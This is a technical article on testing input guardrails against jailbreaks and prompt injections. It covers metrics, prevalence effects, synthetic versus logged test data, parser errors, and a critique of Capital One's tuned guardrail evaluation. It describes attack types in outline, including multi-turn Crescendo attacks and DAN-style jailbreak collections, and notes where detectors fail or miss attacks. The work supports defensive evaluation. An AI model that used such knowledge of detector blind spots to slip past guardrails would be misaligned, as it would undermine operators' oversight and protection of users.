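# Evaluating guardrail systems on mixed synthetic and real-log data: test sets, metrics and pitfalls

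## What a guardrail test measures

An input guardrail is a classifier that checks each message before it reaches a large language model. Companies put guardrails in front of chatbots and other AI products mainly to stop two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a message written to make a model produce something its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the application. The guardrail forwards a message unchanged unless it looks like an attack, in which case the guardrail blocks it and the user gets a refusal. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that such detectors are much more practical than defences that change the model itself, because the main model needs no retraining.

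To test a guardrail, an evaluator runs it on messages with known labels and counts its mistakes. Most test sets combine attacks written or generated for testing with conversations from live services, stripped of personal details. The choice of messages and metric can each change the result a great deal, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two guardrails.

### Scores and verdicts

Some guardrails output a number. Typically, a small language model with a classification layer on top gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail flags every message that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Other guardrails are language models that write a verdict as text: "safe" or "unsafe", "yes" or "no", or a short piece of JSON. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the first type as a risk score compared with a fixed cut-off,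 and the second as a supervising model that receives an instruction plus the content and returns accept or reject.

Developers can build either kind from much the same base model. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes two versions of a guard for model answers. The first wrote a label. The second replaces the part of the network that produces text with a single linear layer that outputs a probability of "unsafe". This version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it, and writing out a label at every step would have been too slow. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3Guard family includes both kinds.

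A guardrail that returns a score can be tested at many thresholds, but one that returns only a verdict has no threshold to vary. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences at IBM and could give no threshold-free score for eight of them, most of which return only yes or no. A program also has to read the written verdict, and parsing errors alone can shift the result. Some guardrails return both a verdict and a score. In OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, a documented check for developers, a general-purpose language model writes a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the suggested starting threshold is 0.7.

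### Four outcomes

Every message in a test set ends up in one of four cells.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): a missed attack |
| Legitimate message | False positive (FP): a blocked user | True negative (TN) |

The standard metrics are ratios of these counts:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

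Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate messages that it flags. (Some papers report specificity instead, which is 1 minus the FPR.) Recall depends only on the attacks in the test set, and the FPR only on the legitimate messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks. It depends on both kinds of message, so it changes when the evaluator adds more of either. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it changes too. F1 also leaves out true negatives. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, as a result, swapping the names of the two classes can give the same predictions a very different score.

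Accuracy, the share of messages a guardrail classifies correctly, is close to useless when attacks are rare. One of Zizzo and colleagues' two test sets has 376 attacks among 10,703 messages. On that set, a guardrail that let everything through would be 96.5% accurate, slightly ahead of Meta's safety model Llama Guard 2, at 96.1%.

The false-positive rate is the metric users notice most, but evaluations often omit it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences and found a usable false-positive rate for only three, each measured under different conditions.

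### Thresholds, ROC-AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate users but misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues measured this for PromptGuard, another detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the injections in their benchmark and flagged 2.9% of the legitimate messages. Lowering the false-positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which reduced recall to 12.8%. A score of 0.999 from such a model therefore does not mean a 99.9% chance of an attack.

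A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC (also AUROC), equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate message, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would tolerate.

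Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this. The evaluator decides what share of legitimate messages the service may block, say 1%, sets the threshold at the score that only the top 1% of legitimate messages exceed, and reports the recall at that threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) define the threshold for an allowed false-positive rate α as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on a calibration set of legitimate messages.

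A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still have low recall at a fixed false-positive rate. In the comparison by Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had a ROC-AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, yet at a 1% false-positive rate InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard 12.8%. Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger gap with MTK, a detector that works from the internal activations of the protected model. On Llama 3, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at a nominal 5% false-positive rate. On Llama 2, its recall for the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attacks had nearly identical scores just under the threshold. Recall at one fixed rate can therefore depend on a tiny difference in the threshold, and it's safer to report it at two or three rates.

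With its default model, gpt-4.1-mini, OpenAI's check has a ROC-AUC of 0.928 but zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Its published precision is 0.968 at both 80% and 90% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 3% if the sample is balanced. The model probably outputs only a few distinct confidence values and gives the highest one to more than 1% of legitimate conversations, so the only way to keep false positives within 1% is to flag nothing.

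Published recall at a fixed false-positive rate also tends to overstate a guardrail's performance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same legitimate messages it then scores, and acknowledges that a real deployment would have to choose the threshold in advance. Jacob and colleagues did the same and wrote that they should have used separate data.

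### Why test sets mix sources

The most faithful test set would be a random sample of live traffic, labelled by hand, but attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand is an attack, an evaluator has to label a million messages to find a thousand attacks, and those will be whatever attackers tried that month. Even in ToxicChat, a public collection of real prompts to a chatbot demo, only about 7% of the test prompts are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, and toxicity is a much wider category than jailbreaks.

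Evaluators therefore write attacks, generate them or take them from public collections. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) explains why one such benchmark includes synthetic data. Its 8,182 safe conversations come from existing dialogue collections. The synthetic data adds attack types that those collections barely contain, such as a single malicious turn in an otherwise ordinary chat. It also adds hard benign prompts, which are legitimate messages that resemble attacks. Real safe conversations seldom look like jailbreaks, so a test without these prompts would make false positives seem rarer than they are.

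Manufactured attacks may not resemble the ones that people send. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran one detector, GradSafe, against the same 2,000 real conversations with two sets of attacks. On 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81. On 149 successful conversations from Crescendo, an automated method in which another model leads the target towards the harmful request in small steps, it reached 0.50, no better than chance. The automated messages used neutral, formal language and rarely made the harmful aim explicit. Neither set is a sample of live attacks, so the result doesn't establish which is more realistic, but it does mean that recall measured on one set of attacks may not hold for another.

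Legitimate traffic is even harder to invent. Sheta and colleagues first tested against 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated on subjects like cooking and travel. With a three-turn window, the detector scored a ROC-AUC of 0.98, and the threshold that gave the best F1 flagged 8.7% of these conversations. On real conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.76 and the same threshold flagged 90.9%. Some of that gap comes from length. Most of the synthetic conversations had two turns, and longer conversations have more chances to cross the threshold because the detector takes the highest score from any part of a conversation. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge the length mismatch, but their experiment does not separate its effect from that of the synthetic conversations' tidier content.

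The same problem occurs with human-written text. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of human-written training instructions, to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate, then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the protected model. With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. Calibrating on 200 ToxicChat prompts instead gave lower rates.

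Two studies from outside security suggest how synthetic users differ from real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries to a Danish search assistant with three synthetic sets. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words, and only about a fifth were well-formed sentences. Single words made up 8.8% of the real queries but at most 0.2% of any synthetic set. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of the turns by human customers were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. A guardrail tested only on polite, full sentences has therefore not been tested on much of the input it will receive in use.

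Test sets therefore usually combine synthetic attacks with logged legitimate messages. If all the attacks come from one source and all the legitimate messages from another, a guardrail can score well by recognising the source. OpenAI's benchmark takes its attacks from three public collections, while its legitimate conversations were each expanded by gpt-4.1 from a single prompt into five turns, so the two classes could differ in style as well as intent. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found this problem in a related kind of system, detectors that look for attacks in records of AI agents' tool calls. One design reached a ROC-AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested within a single benchmark, where generator templates and fixed attack strings were enough to tell the classes apart. When trained on a different benchmark,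 neither that design nor any other detector beat chance on the first.

### Precision depends on how common attacks are

The prevalence in a mixed test set (the share of messages that are attacks) is also artificial, because whoever builds the set chooses it. OpenAI sampled half attacks and half benign messages. Across eleven evaluations of agent detectors, Abbasi and colleagues found shares from 16.5% to 86.3%, and none of the evaluations varied the share to test its effect.

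What would happen follows from the definitions. Take N messages, a share p of them attacks, and a guardrail with recall R and false-positive rate f. There are pN attacks, of which it flags pRN. There are (1 − p)N legitimate messages, of which it flags (1 − p)fN. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator takes over. At one attack per thousand messages, even a guardrail with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% before half of its flags are correct. (*PIDS-Bench* (2026) works out the resulting collapse in precision for two injection detectors.)

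In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested the formula on data with known answers, using a program that detects economic announcements from jumps in futures prices. The program's precision averaged 0.955 on two pools of dates where nearly every candidate was a real announcement. On a third pool, where about one in ten candidates was real, the formula predicted a precision of 0.177 and the measured value was 0.183. They conclude that recall and false-positive rate measured on one pool also apply to another, but precision does not.

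That is much too optimistic for guardrails. The false-positive rate carries over only if the legitimate messages stay similar, and in the ToxicChat result above they didn't. Abbasi and colleagues held prevalence at 2% and changed only the proportion of hard benign cases among the negatives, which moved one detector's precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The formula corrects for how common attacks are, but not for an f measured on legitimate messages that differ from those the guardrail will see in use.

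F1 written in the same terms is 2pR / (p + pR + (1 − p)f). This gives a useful floor. A guardrail that flags every message has R = 1 and f = 1, so its precision is p and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A guardrail that flags every input scores an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything is the best policy for maximising expected F1 when a classifier has no information. At the lowest and highest attack shares that Abbasi and colleagues recorded, 16.5% and 86.3%, this policy scores 0.28 and 0.93.

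Some published scores are no higher than this floor. Sheta and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.3494 for Llama Guard 3, which they ran on user turns only, a narrower job than the one it was built for. Their set has 537 attacks and 2,000 legitimate conversations, which gives a floor of 0.3494, so even at its best threshold the model did no better than flagging every conversation. On the smaller test set of Zizzo and colleagues, the floor is 0.068, and a guardrail modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit scored 0.056.

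The same arithmetic helps to explain why Granite Guardian 3.0, IBM's own guardrail, had a lower F1 on one test set than on another despite a higher recall. On the larger set of Zizzo and colleagues, with 16% attacks, its recall was 0.916 and its F1 was 0.911. On the smaller set, with 3.5% attacks, its recall was 0.944 and its F1 was 0.560. Calculated from the published figures, its false-positive rate rose from about 1.9% to about 5.2%. Even if that rate had stayed at 1.9%, the F1 would have dropped to about 0.77, because attacks make up a smaller share of the second set.

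### Two guardrails, two rankings

Suppose guardrail A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and guardrail B has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.002. An evaluator tests both on a balanced test set, and then an operator runs both on a million live messages, 1,000 of which are attacks.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, balanced test set | 0.964 | 0.918 |
| Attacks caught, of 1,000 | 950 | 850 |
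| Legitimate messages blocked, of 999,000 | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Precision, live traffic | 0.045 | 0.298 |
| F1, live traffic | 0.087 | 0.442 |

Neither guardrail changes from the first row to the last. Setting their F1 formulas equal gives a prevalence of about 13%. A scores higher when attacks are more common than that, and B scores higher when they are rarer. Every attack share in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues is above 13%, so A would have ranked first on a test set with any of those proportions.

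The F1 scores alone don't show that B is the better guardrail, because the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the live traffic, A stops 100 more attacks than B and blocks 17,982 more legitimate messages. A is the better choice if one missed attack does more harm than about 180 wrongly blocked messages, and B if it does less. Artificial Analysis similarly notes that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses more easily than constant refusals, while a single miss may be unacceptable in a clinical tool. Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 doesn't remove the need to weigh these harms, because, as Lipton and colleagues show, that threshold depends on the scores of the whole batch and doesn't account for the harm from errors. The break-even point also depends on prevalence. If attacks were ten times rarer, at one per ten thousand messages, A would be the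 better choice only if a missed attack did more harm than about 1,800 wrongly blocked messages.

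## Capital One's input judge: public attacks and synthetic safe queries

The US bank Capital One has published an evaluation that took its attacks from public collections and used a language model to write all the legitimate messages. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to act as input guardrails for a conversational assistant: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Those models are now well out of date. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) compares a new guardrail with much later models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Gemma 4. Capital One's test design is less dated, and the appendices describe it in enough detail to check.

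### An explanation before the verdict

The guardrail's prompt contains the user's message and a policy against fraud, illegal activity and jailbreaks. The model writes a short explanation, then answers "Violation exists?" with yes or no. The main assistant receives the explanation and the answer and decides how to reply. Kazemi Rad and colleagues wanted the explanation because an assistant often has to do more than allow or block a message, and because regulated companies may need a record for auditors. They also expected a model to judge better if it explained itself first. When the untuned models did this, F1 and recall rose or held steady for all of them except Mixtral, but the best F1 was still well below 0.80, according to Capital One's summary of the work.

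The researchers made this comparison only on untuned models, so it's unclear how much the explanation helps after tuning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a guardrail with and without reasoning, kept the data and everything else the same, and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *AdaGuard* describes a guardrail that reasons on only about a third of examples and has the same F1 as a version that always reasons.

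Kazemi Rad and colleagues tuned the models on 400 messages, half of them attacks. Mixtral drafted an explanation and verdict for each message, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce the corrected answers. The researchers then tried two methods that also learn from bad answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer a good answer over a bad one to the same message, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label on each answer. The researchers prepared three flawed answers per message, some with faulty reasoning and others without the fields that a program needs to read the verdict.

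### Where the messages came from

| Source | Contents | Messages selected |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | 128 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 harmful instructions written by ChatGPT | 100 |
| Forbidden Question Set | 390 questions written by GPT-4 about banned uses | 180 |
| Jailbreak Prompt Set | 1,405 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets | 1,405 |
| Safe queries | Everyday requests written by Mixtral 8x7B | 3,600 |

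The researchers set aside 200 attacks and 200 safe queries for tuning, which left a test set of about 6,800 messages, half attacks and half safe. The four public sources don't contain 3,400 separate attacks, so many of the test attacks combine a jailbreak prompt with a question. According to the appendix, 240 jailbreak prompts need such a question, and the rest work alone.

The definition of an attack is broad. One tuning example is a request for the assistant to play "FFAI", a family-friendly AI. The researchers labelled it a violation because any request to adopt another persona could be an attempted jailbreak. They gave the same label to a request for a short story about evading the police in a car chase. Mixtral had labelled both requests as safe in its draft answers.

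### What tuning changed

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, with DPO and KTO adding a little. Llama 3 8B with DPO performed best overall, with an F1 of 0.961, a recall of 93.3% (which the paper calls the attack detection ratio) and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The ranking of the four models is less certain than the gain from tuning, because the researchers searched for good training settings only on Mistral 7B and reused them for the other three. They also suspect the larger models needed more training data.

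The untuned models were weakest on jailbreak prompts that contained no harmful question. One model's recall on these was 7.5 times lower than on jailbreak prompts with a harmful question attached. Tuning helped most on the prompts without a harmful question.

Tuning also lowered the invalid response ratio, the share of answers without a valid verdict, from 16.8% for the untuned Llama 3 8B to 0.3% after DPO. On 6,800 messages, that is a drop from about 1,140 invalid answers to about 20. In the published examples, the untuned model refused a harmful request or started to answer it instead of classifying it. If most of the invalid answers were refusals of harmful requests, the reported gain in recall depends partly on whether the scoring program counted them as misses.

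False positives rose from 0.1% of the safe queries with the untuned Llama 3 8B to 1.6% with the KTO version, or from roughly 3 to 54 of 3,400. In one, a user with Parkinson's disease had trouble typing account details and wanted a workaround. Others asked how to change a username in the mobile app, or complained that the assistant had run out of jokes. Kazemi Rad and colleagues accept the increase because they consider missing an attack more serious than refusing a customer, and Capital One adds that the rate isn't high enough to hurt customer satisfaction. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. At one attack per thousand messages, even the best model's false positive rate of 0.8% would mean that only about one flag in ten was correct.

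### The comparison with public guardrails

Kazemi Rad and colleagues then compared the DPO version of Llama 3 8B with three public guardrails. They ran Llama Guard 2 on the whole test set after adding a category for fraud and jailbreaks to its policy. They tested PromptGuard and DeBERTaV3, an injection detector from ProtectAI, only on the jailbreaks and safe queries.

| Guardrail | Test messages | F1 | Recall | FPR |
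|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with DPO | All | 0.961 | 93.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | All | 0.692 | 54.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with DPO | Jailbreaks and safe queries | 0.961 | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| DeBERTaV3 | Jailbreaks and safe queries | 0.814 | 71.2% | 3.3% |
| PromptGuard | Jailbreaks and safe queries | 0.638 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

PromptGuard blocked nearly all the safe queries and Llama Guard 2 let nearly all of them through, yet PromptGuard's F1 score is only slightly lower.

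To compare PromptGuard with a guardrail that flags everything, we need the share of attacks in the smaller set. The paper doesn't give it, but PromptGuard's three scores determine it. Solving the formula for F1 in terms of recall R, false-positive rate f and attack share p gives

p = F1 × f / (2R − F1 × (1 + R − f)) = 0.638 × 0.998 / (1.964 − 0.638 × 0.984) ≈ 0.477

The same share reproduces DeBERTaV3's published F1 of 0.814, so the figures are consistent. At that share, flagging every message would give an F1 of about 0.65, which is the floor.

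PromptGuard's 0.638 is just below that. It flagged safe queries slightly more often than attacks, so its verdicts were slightly worse than random guessing. The set has 3,400 safe queries and about 3,100 jailbreaks. PromptGuard let through only about 63 of these messages, and about 56 of those were attacks.

The likely cause is how the researchers read PromptGuard's output. The model labels text as benign, injection or jailbreak, according to Meta's documentation, *Prompt Guard 86M*. The injection label covers any text that looks like an instruction to a language model, and is meant for web pages and other third-party material, where instructions are out of place. Most user messages are instructions, so Meta recommends using only the jailbreak label for them. On Meta's test sets, the false-positive rate was between 0.4% and 5.3%.

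Jacob and colleagues noticed that PromptGuard gave even "hello!" the injection label. After consulting its developers, they counted only the jailbreak label, which gave the false-positive rate of 2.9% in their benchmark. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't say which labels they counted, but including injections would explain their false-positive rate of 99.8% on everyday requests. Li and Liu (2024) similarly found in *InjecGuard* that PromptGuard caught 97.1% of attacks but passed only 26.8% of ordinary benign prompts, and just 3 of 339 benign prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Meta removed the injection label from the next version, explaining in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that it was "too broad to be useful".

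The paper's wording also exaggerates the gains. It says the tuned model beats Llama Guard 2's recall "by 172%", but that figure is the ratio of the two recalls (93.3 / 54.2 = 1.72). The actual gain is 72%, or 39 percentage points. The paper also claims a 275% reduction in the false-positive rate, although no rate can fall by more than 100%. That figure is also a ratio (2.2 / 0.8 = 2.75), and the actual reduction is 64%. The largest gains from supervised fine-tuning, given as 227% in F1 and 344% in recall, are probably ratios too. If so, and if both belong to the same model and its false-positive rate was close to zero, recall rose from about 27% to about 92%, and F1 from about 0.42 to 0.96.

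The tuned model still has a large lead over Llama Guard 2 and DeBERTaV3, but it had two advantages. It was trained on messages from the same sources as the test set, which could have helped it a lot. The researchers also chose it as the best of twelve tuned versions after scoring all of them on that test set, which probably helped only a little.

### When the source gives away the label

In this test set, every message containing text from a public attack collection is an attack, and every other message is safe. A guardrail could score well just by learning what Mixtral's everyday queries look like and flagging anything else.

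About nine in ten test attacks contain a prompt from a single collection, which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Do Anything Now*. The collection's jailbreak prompts average 555 tokens (roughly 400 words), whereas the safe queries printed in the Capital One paper are one to three sentences long. Many of the jailbreaks are variants of one another, and Shen and colleagues grouped them into 131 families of similar wording. Kazemi Rad and colleagues kept tuning queries out of the test set, but they don't describe keeping whole families apart, so a test prompt could be a near copy of a tuning prompt.

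The Capital One team meant the safe queries to represent everyday use, "ensuring a clear distinction from adversarial inputs". This was reasonable for their main question, which was how much a small tuning set could improve a guardrail. But it left the test with few, if any, hard benign prompts, so the false-positive rate of 0.8% is probably lower than it would be with harder ones. They acknowledge that their data doesn't cover every kind of attack and that this could limit the use of the tuned models in production. The rest of their discussion of limitations covers computing costs and training data, and doesn't mention that the attacks and safe queries came from different sources.

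Some of the paper's results limit this explanation. Length can't be the only cue, because the KTO version of Mixtral caught 96.1% of the harmful questions that had no jailbreak prompt attached, and these are usually short. The untuned models weren't trained on this split between sources, so the problem mainly affects the gain from tuning. That gain is the paper's main result, though, and the low false-positive rate doesn't rule out the problem, because a guardrail that recognised Mixtral's queries would have a low rate too.

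One published example suggests that a model can reach the correct verdict while misreading the message. A user wrote some odd text about "cyberchess", then asked how to create a fake persona to manipulate someone. The KTO version of Llama 3 8B flagged the message, but its explanation was that the user wanted help planning self-harm or suicide. A single example can't show how often this happens, and F1 counts the verdict as correct whether or not the explanation is right.

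In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, several of which contain only attacks or only benign prompts. A simple classifier using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Attack detectors trained on the same model's activations had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset entirely from training. He doesn't claim that recognising the dataset caused the whole drop. Datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts also showed a gap, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the result.

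A quick first check on the Capital One data would be to train a classifier to predict each query's source. It should use only superficial features such as length, punctuation and opening words, because source and label coincide in this data and a classifier given the full text could succeed by detecting attacks. An F1 near 0.96 would mean that the test can't distinguish a guardrail that detects attacks from one that detects formats. A low score would be less informative, since a language model can pick up subtler differences in style.

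A better control would be to run the tuned guardrail, unchanged, on safe messages written in the style of the attacks. Shen and colleagues collected about 13,700 regular prompts alongside the jailbreaks, mostly from the same sites. These could be used, but someone would have to relabel them first, because many are role-play requests, which Capital One's policy counts as attacks. If the false-positive rate on the safe prompts were far above 0.8%, the guardrail would have been relying at least partly on style. For the reverse test, an evaluator could have Mixtral write fraud requests in the voice of an ordinary bank customer and check whether recall stays near 93%.

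## OpenSOC-AI: how reading the verdict changes the score

Capital One's untuned Llama 3 8B often gave answers without a valid verdict, but a parser, the program that extracts the verdict, can also miss one that is there. In an audit of OpenSOC-AI, a small model that classifies security logs, accuracy on the same 50 outputs was 0% with one parser and 76% with another.

OpenSOC-AI is a log classifier, not an input guardrail. It labels records of past events, such as a run of failed logins, and doesn't block anything. But as with an input guardrail, a model writes free text, and a program searches that text for a fixed pattern and misses any answer that doesn't match.

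### A space instead of an underscore

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) audited their own system. They retrained it from scratch by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 450 labelled log entries, then tested it on 50 others. For each entry, the model writes a short report with named fields, including the type of threat and its severity.

The training template calls the threat field "THREAT_TYPE", but the retrained model wrote "Threat Type", probably because of TinyLlama's earlier training. The strict parser ignored capitalisation but required the underscore, so it found no threat type in any of the 50 reports. It raised no error, and the scoring program counted 50 mistakes and reported 0% accuracy. A tolerant parser that also accepted spaces and hyphens found the field, and 38 of the 50 labels were correct.

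The severity field works as a control. "Severity" is a single word, so the strict parser could read it just by ignoring capitalisation, and severity accuracy was 58% under both parsers. Both parsers were also given the same outputs from the same model, so the name of the threat field caused the 0%.

The control doesn't fully explain the 76%, because the tolerant parser also mapped detailed labels to broad categories, so that "SQL injection – union" counted as "SQL injection". A parser that fixed only the field name might have produced a lower score, but Garware and Zisad didn't test one.

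A tolerant parser can also create false matches. OpenSOC-AI's parser requires a keyword for the correct category to appear in the answer, but the paper doesn't measure how often it accepts a wrong answer. OpenSOC-AI advises readers to treat published accuracy from pattern-matching parsers as a lower bound, but that is guaranteed only if the parser never marks a wrong answer as correct. This mistake is easy to make with guardrails because "unsafe" contains "safe", so a parser that looks for "safe" anywhere in the answer finds it in both verdicts.

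The original paper reported a score of 68% for OpenSOC-AI, not 0%. Garware and Zisad say their strict parser follows the original pipeline, but they don't explain why that pipeline worked on the first model and failed completely on the retrained one. The first model may have kept the underscore, or the original parser may have accepted more variations than the copy.

Fifty examples are enough to establish a gap this large, but not much else. Only one is benign, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate. Claude Sonnet, which Garware and Zisad tested for comparison, also scored exactly 58% on severity. The match is either chance or a reason to check the severity scoring too. Garware and Zisad attribute it to the parser reading that field correctly, but a working parser doesn't make two different models equally accurate.

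### Reading the wrong token

A program can read the verdict from the model's probabilities instead of searching the text. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the next token is the verdict, the program can compare the probabilities of the two labels.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, did this with two guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Neither starts its answer with the verdict, because Llama Guard first writes two line breaks and WildGuard first writes "Harmful request:". When the researchers read the first token as the verdict, one guardrail appeared to block nothing. When they read the correct position, both guardrails blocked almost every harmful request in plain text. The published rates imply 98 of 100 for Llama Guard and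 99 of 100 for WildGuard.

The comparison gave no warning because it picks the more probable label even when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose the "unsafe" label has a probability of 0.97 at the correct position and the "safe" label 0.02. At the wrong position, "unsafe" might have 0.00001 and "safe" 0.00003. The program would then return "safe", although the model was about to write a line break.

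To catch this, Zhang and colleagues add the two label probabilities together and report the average sum for each run. At the correct position, the sum should be close to 1 because a guardrail trained to answer in a fixed format is unlikely to output anything else there. In the example, it is 0.99 at the correct position and 0.00004 at the wrong one. They treat a value well below 1 as a format failure rather than a finding about the guardrail.

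The sum can also be low at the correct position if the program looks for the wrong version of a label. Many models use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* handles this by adding up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across variants in case and spacing, then computing P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This ratio looks like an ordinary score even if both probabilities are close to zero. With the tiny probabilities above, the ratio would give a 25% chance that the message is unsafe. An evaluator therefore has to record the sum before dividing by it.

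An average can still hide a small group of failures. If the label probabilities sum to almost 0 on 2% of messages and almost 1 on the rest, the average sum is about 0.98. It would be safer to also report the share of messages with a low sum, separately for attacks and benign messages.

### Four ways to score an unreadable answer

An evaluator can drop an unreadable answer, count it as safe, count it as an attack, or run the guardrail again. Suppose a test set has 500 attacks and 500 benign messages. The guardrail gives a readable verdict on 400 of the attacks and flags 380 of those. It gives a readable verdict on 490 of the benign messages and flags 10 of those.

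| Unreadable answers | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 380 | 20 | 10 | 480 | 95.0% | 2.0% | 0.962 |
| Counted as safe | 380 | 120 | 10 | 490 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 0.854 |
| Counted as attacks | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.960 |

Excluding messages without a readable verdict gives the highest F1, but a live service has to either forward or block them, so the score that matters is the one for whichever it will do. If it forwards them, the guardrail stops 76% of attacks, not 95%. If it blocks them, F1 hardly differs from the first row, but it refuses twice as many legitimate users.

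Some answers may stay unreadable after a retry, so the service still needs a rule for handling them. Suppose a second attempt gives a verdict on 50 of the 100 attacks that first got unreadable answers, flagging 40, and on 5 of the 10 such benign messages, flagging none. If the service lets through the messages that still have no verdict, F1 is 0.903.

Some evaluations mark every unreadable answer as wrong, as the strict parser in effect did for OpenSOC-AI. In the example, this gives an F1 of 0.844, lower than in any row of the table. No service would behave this way, since it would have to let attacks through and block benign messages whenever the answer was unreadable.

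Dropping answers does little harm when they are few and evenly spread. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, drops unreadable grades on the grounds that they make up less than 3% of each model's grades and that each type of failure is about equally common in the conditions it compares. In the worked example, the unreadable answers are neither few nor evenly spread.

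Often the treatment is a default in the code. *RePolicy* (2026) compares guardrails that judge the recorded behaviour of AI agents. Before scoring, its program checks that each guardrail has a valid label for all 7,369 records. But for one guardrail, AgentDoG, the program labels an answer "safe" unless its first line begins with "unsafe", so an empty reply or a refusal would count as "safe" and pass the check.

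Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a parser default with the opposite effect. Leong asked general-purpose models to rate the risk of each message from 0 to 1, with a limit of 16 tokens. Twelve of 31 models seemed to rate everything close to 1, including harmless messages. Several were reasoning models that had used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the parser turned into a 1. Leong had first suspected the models' safety training. If the default had been 0, the same failure would have let every attack through.

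A default can even make a broken system look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search for better grading prompts that replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder. The model's replies became unreadable, and the program gave each one a default score of 3. Because that was close to the scores human graders usually gave, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search therefore chose the broken prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

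### Parsing errors by class and cause

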